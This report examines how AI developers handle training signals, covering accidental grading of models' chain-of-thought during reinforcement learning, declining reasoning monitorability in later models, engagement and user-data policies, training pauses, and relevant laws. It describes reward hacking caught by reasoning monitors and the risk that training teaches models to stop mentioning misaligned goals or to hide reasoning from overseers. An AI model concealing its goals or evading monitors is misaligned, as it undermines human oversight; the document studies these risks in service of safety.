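Using a new automated system, OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some reinforcement learning runs for several released models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

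A technical error at Anthropic exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate mistake had already affected under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of its training.

Competition probably didn't cause these accidents directly, since nobody had decided that the policy was too great a disadvantage. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic could have built a fairly reliable process for catching such errors in a couple of person-weeks. Reading 100 random examples of what the grader received would have had a 99.98% chance of revealing an error present in 8% of examples, but only a 1% chance of revealing one present in 0.01%. Redwood guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Hurry may have contributed,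 and rivals are one reason to hurry, but the accidents are mainly evidence of poor process.

### What outsiders could check

When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning out of training. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models whose reasoning it had graded. OpenAI hadn't noticed this, and Redwood's researchers had no way to know, even though they follow the subject closely.

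OpenAI later showed Redwood Research a draft of its account and added information that Redwood asked for. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. But it adds that public evidence can't settle the question, because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as a commercial secret.

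The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal and lost reward for it in 0.1% of those, that would be 15 attempts per million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake). Whether that is enough to teach a model to stop mentioning such goals depends on the total number of attempts. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that training had suppressed something concerning, and added that the published evidence wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

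Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored 21 things that developers could disclose. Training pressure on the reasoning got five out of five for informativeness but one out of five for how well outsiders could verify it. The paper therefore recommends five other disclosures, mostly measurements of the finished model. In its audit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each fully reported only one of the five: how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning. The scores are the judgment of a few researchers.

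Measuring the finished model also has problems. Google assessed that Gemini 4 Argon was no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling what appears in its reasoning, after allowing for length. But Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, which makes it a poor standard for comparison. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test didn't exist yet.

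### Keeping the policy and losing the benefit

Even if a developer doesn't grade a model's reasoning, the model's design can make that reasoning less informative. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that a model can do only so much computation in one step, so to solve a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. If a design allows more computation per step, the model has less to write down.

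In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra could also do many more tasks without any written reasoning. News reports attributed this to a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed those reports. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if they were true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

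Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, who had helped write the 2025 recommendation, warned against a race into unmonitorability. Davies and Bearman think most frontier developers value monitorability but may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that rivals will do the same. They also conclude from Astra's release that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

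The cost of keeping reasoning visible is uncertain. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon and Astra the same intelligence score, but Argon produced an average of 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000. If the whole difference came from visible reasoning, Argon would need 130% more tokens but, at standard prices, cost only 22% more per task. The two models differ in many other ways, and Google says Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, so this comparison gives only a rough indication of the cost. But even 22% is more than the 10% performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

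### Promises about engagement

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. About two months later, the staff memo that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

Someone can visit a product every day and still leave quickly, so a promise not to optimise for engagement is firm only if it names the metrics it covers and rules out using them to reward the model in training, set staff targets or choose between finished versions.

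A subscription business may lose very little money by not training on time spent. A subscriber who gets an answer in five minutes pays the same monthly fee as one who talks for an hour, and uses less computing power. A company that earns most of its income from advertising would give up much more by keeping a promise to ignore time spent, because longer visits leave room for more adverts. Outsiders would still have trouble confirming that the company had kept its promise.

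### Limits on user data

By default, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train on what business customers send through their paid services. This leaves much useful data unused, but it helps sell the services, since a bank or law firm might refuse to send confidential files to a supplier that trained on them. Rivals have matched the restriction for the same reason.

Consumers have less bargaining power. Anthropic used to leave their chats out of training by default, while OpenAI and Google used them unless people opted out. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. It said the data would improve safety and skills such as coding. Anthropic therefore dropped a restriction that its main rivals hadn't adopted, as we would expect if competition pushes developers to use every available signal. The example is imperfect because chats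 can also serve as text to imitate or material for safety research, not only as a source of rewards.

Small product design choices can also expand the data a company may use. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about Anthropic complained that rating a chat when prompted gives the company access to the whole conversation, and that people can easily press the rating key by accident.

### Pauses and internal models

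OpenAI made a more obvious sacrifice in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra and was pausing work and slowing the model down. OpenAI began a broader pause in frontier training eleven days later, which *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes as a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as the reasons.

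Cotra notes that Anthropic, a rival, also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety. Neither company seems to have made its slowdown depend on the other's. Cotra also warns that companies don't yet make standard, structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to police.

The pauses were short. Astra came out about four weeks after the first announcement. On 23 October, 66 days after the second announcement, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment and the resumption of frontier training. OpenAI still gave something up, because even a few weeks can matter in this industry. But if a developer resumes training with the same rewards after a pause, it has only delayed using them.

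Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

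A developer earns nothing from customers on an internal-only model, but can still use it to write code and do research. If it speeds up work on the next model, the company may lose less than the value of the sales it gives up. The company also has every reason to train that model on the best signals available. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding a model back out of caution, or because it is expensive to run or unfinished. For example, Google was giving Argon only to selected users at the end of September, but we can't tell why from the limited release alone.

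### What laws and bills cover

Current rules mostly concern testing, disclosure and release. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering training signals. It requires companies that make general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, including their training methods and what they designed the model to optimise for. A regulator could learn from this that a company rewards engagement or grades the model's reasoning, but the documentation requirement doesn't prohibit either practice.

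Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary code of practice. According to Constantin, the code turns the 2025 request to evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A company that signs the code would have to report a decline like Astra's but would not have to prevent it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new frontier models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties. Neither law specifies which signals developers should use, but California's forbids them from making false statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that wrote its policy on reasoning into its framework would therefore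 have to follow the policy until it revised the framework. The fine is small for a frontier developer, and someone would first have to discover the breach.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

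| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Nothing in Transformer's account suggests that any of the proposals would restrict training signals directly. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might at least see what a company rewards if the final text gave them access to training code, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Its liability rule could also discourage companies from using a signal whose errors hurt outsiders, though tracing harm to a reward is usually difficult.

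Some researchers want rules that cover more of the training process. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping models' reasoning readable. As Davies and Bearman summarise their proposals, training practices should face more scrutiny for whether they encourage opaque reasoning, and a developer that moves away from written reasoning should have to show that its model can still be monitored. Shah and Dragan work for a frontier developer, so these rules would bind their own employer as well as its rivals. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) similarly argues, from a legal point of view, that gains in capability must not reduce scrutiny.

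### Cheap and costly restraint

The policy against grading reasoning disproves the claim that developers train on every signal that could help. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that competition pushes them to use every signal whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Grading reasoning gives a temporary gain and then makes cheating harder to find, so a company that cared only about its product might also decide against it. The same company would not train on business customers' data, to avoid losing those customers.

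Developers have been less likely to keep holding back when doing so had significant drawbacks. OpenAI released Astra despite its less informative reasoning, and Anthropic began using consumers' chats. The pauses of August 2026 are the best counterevidence, but they followed an alarming public incident and ended within months.

The policy of leaving reasoning ungraded could become harder to justify. In the training run that Baker and colleagues studied, a monitor caught 35 percentage points more of the cheats when it could read the model's reasoning. The policy protects that advantage. If models wrote down less of their thinking and the advantage shrank to five points, the policy would protect much less, while any benefit from grading would remain. If the careful version of the pressure argument is right, the policy will therefore weaken first where written reasoning has become least useful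 to monitors. Researchers could test this, because all three companies already report how much the reasoning helps.

In a decisive counterexample, a developer would give up a signal with a large and lasting benefit. For example, it might train two copies of a model, one with the signal and one without, and find month after month that customers preferred the first in 60% of comparisons, but sell the second because it feared harm to people who weren't its customers. At least one rival would have to be winning business by using the signal. Auditors who could read the reward code would also need to confirm that the developer wasn't using the signal in another way, such as to choose between finished versions of the model.

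The developer would also have to leave the signal unused over several generations of models without a law requiring it. If it started using the signal once its sales began to suffer, and its internal records showed that this was the reason, the case would become some of the best evidence for the pressure argument.
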